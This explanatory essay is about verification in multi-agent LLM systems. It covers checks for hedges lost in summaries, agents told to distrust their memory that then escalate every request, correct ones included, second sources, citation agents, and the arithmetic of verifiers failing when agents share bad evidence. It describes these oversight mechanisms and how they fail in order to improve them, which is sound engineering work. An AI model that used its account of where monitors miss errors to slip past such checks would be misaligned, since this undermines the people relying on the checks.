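The test was very small, and Kwon's automatic scoring sometimes counted a reworded hedge as a lost one. The results still suggest running the check after the last rewrite, or sending the repaired record on without summarising it again.

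Labelled fields make this final check easier. Kwon's checker doesn't allow the certainty field to read "asserted" if the original hedges, or the source and date fields to be empty if the original names a speaker or gives a date. Kwon presents this as a check that needs no model, but the program still has to recognise doubt in the original, so the first rule could miss a phrase like "my sense is".

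### Telling agents to distrust their memory

Even a perfect comparison with the source can't reveal that the source was wrong. One easy response is to tell agents not to rely on their memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon told agents that a remembered value was known to be unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants in the longer access task fell from 77 percent to zero for all five models. In the budget task, wrong approvals fell from about 66 percent to 6 percent for Llama and zero for the others.

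However, the agents also escalated all 72 requests for which their records were correct. Without the instruction, they had decided all of these correctly. If a person needs five minutes for each request, the escalations take six hours, and the agents have saved no work.

The result was almost inevitable and not an overreaction, because the record was the agents' only information about the user's clearance and they had been told to escalate in exactly that situation. Telling an agent to be suspicious can't help it distinguish a good record from a bad one when it has nothing to compare the record with.

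### Adding a second source

Kwon next gave Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B a staff directory. The memory record listed Alice as an admin, while the directory correctly listed her as a viewer. Across 30 requests per model, the agents made no wrong grants and escalated nothing. They granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. The agents followed the directory even when the false memory record carried no warning.

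The directory was reliable by construction. The prompt also called it "authoritative" and told the agents to check their memory against it, so they didn't have to work out which source to trust. The experiment shows that these models can use a good second source when someone points it out, but it didn't test a directory that was out of date or that an attacker had altered.

Suppose a memory record is wrong 20 percent of the time and a directory 5 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the question has a yes or no answer. An agent that always follows the directory is wrong 5 percent of the time. An agent that acts only when the two agree acts on 77 percent of requests and is wrong on about 1.3 percent of those, but somebody has to handle the other 23 percent. The extra accuracy is probably not worth so many interruptions when the request is for a spare part, but it may be when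 the request is for access to sensitive files.

None of this works if the directory gets its entries from the memory store, because the agent would then count one source twice. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates the effect of a shared failure when nine agents vote on a yes/no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20 percent of the time, but in 10 percent of cases they share misleading evidence and each is wrong 80 percent of the time. The majority is wrong in 11.57 percent of all cases. A verifier that replaces every verdict and is wrong only 2 percent of the time reduces this to 2 percent. If the verifier always fails when the agents share bad evidence, and is wrong 2 percent of the time otherwise, the error rate is 11.80 percent, slightly worse than with no verifier.

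Software tests can fail in the same way. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) considers a test that uses few resources but may depend on the same faulty tool as the work it checks, and an independent reviewer that is more reliable but uses more resources.

### Going back to the original documents

An agent can also avoid relayed errors by reading the original document. The planner would then see that the trade report said "may", though it still wouldn't know whether the report was right. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a product that partly works this way. A lead agent sends several subagents to search, combines their findings and decides whether it needs more. A separate citation agent then reads the documents and the finished research report to find the exact place each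 citation should point to.

Anthropic writes that this step ensures "all claims are properly attributed to their sources". But a properly attributed claim can still overstate its source, and the article gives no figures on how many overstated claims the step catches. The source itself may also be poor. Anthropic reports, in a passage Willison quotes, that its early agents favored content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines) over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs.

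There is better evidence about checking memories against the conversations they came from. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 records that language models had written from long conversations. Liu and Zhao first judged each record using only the passages it cited, then added up to 12 earlier passages found by a keyword search. Nearly 60 percent of the records that first seemed unsupported had support elsewhere in the conversation. A check limited to a record's own citations would therefore reject many valid memories.

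Reading more of the conversation helped models keep valid records but didn't reliably help them reject unsupported ones. Among valid records with incomplete citations, Gemma 4 31B accepted 58.0 percent when it saw only the cited passages and 95.5 percent when it saw more of the conversation. But across three open models and several ways of checking, the models accepted 59 to 89 percent of the unsupported records, and adding passages alone made two of the models accept more of them. One likely reason is that a false claim can combine true parts. A conversation may support "the user moved to Boston" and "the user has a new job" without supporting "the user moved to Boston because of the new job".

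Liu and Zhao also found that the models were more likely to reject valid records when asked to confirm additional details, even though those details were all true. Other language models supplied most of the labels for the 400 records, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Original documents also take up a lot of space in an agent's working text. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a developer who asked a main agent to check on its subagents. The tool fetched one subagent's entire transcript, adding tens of thousands of tokens to the main agent's working text. A developer can avoid this by having a separate agent open the document and return the relevant sentence word for word. The planner would then receive the words "may have stopped" in a passage of a few dozen tokens.

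### Choosing what to check

Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. These figures cover whole systems, not just the checking, but they show why rechecking everything is impractical. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a pipeline with a fixed number of tokens per step. After the first step, some of those tokens go to a summary, a verifier and one retry, which leaves the agent fewer for its own work. In this model, checking is worthwhile only if the verifier and the retry prevent more failures than the agent's smaller budget causes.

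When several agents vote, checking the closest votes can leave more errors than checking votes at random. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, the result depends on how often shared evidence makes each agent wrong. If it does so 80 percent of the time, checking the closest 26 percent of votes lowers the error rate to 7.93 percent, compared with 9.06 percent for checking the same number at random. If it does so 90 percent of the time, checking close votes gives an error rate of 9.98 percent, compared with 9.41 percent for random checks. In the 90 percent case, 24 percent of unanimous verdicts are wrong, because agents misled by the same evidence usually agree. Checking wherever the expected benefit is greatest, starting with unanimous votes, lowers the error rate in that case to 6.73 percent.

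A developer needs cases with known answers to estimate these rates for a real system. Checking where the agents got their information takes less work and can give a clue. If nine agents agree but all cite the same trade report, the developer would learn more by calling the supplier than by adding a tenth agent.

The delay matters only if the decision can't wait. With four weeks of stock in the warehouse, the planner loses little by waiting a day for the supplier's answer. If another buyer might take the last replacement parts this afternoon, the planner could place a cancellable order and then call the supplier.
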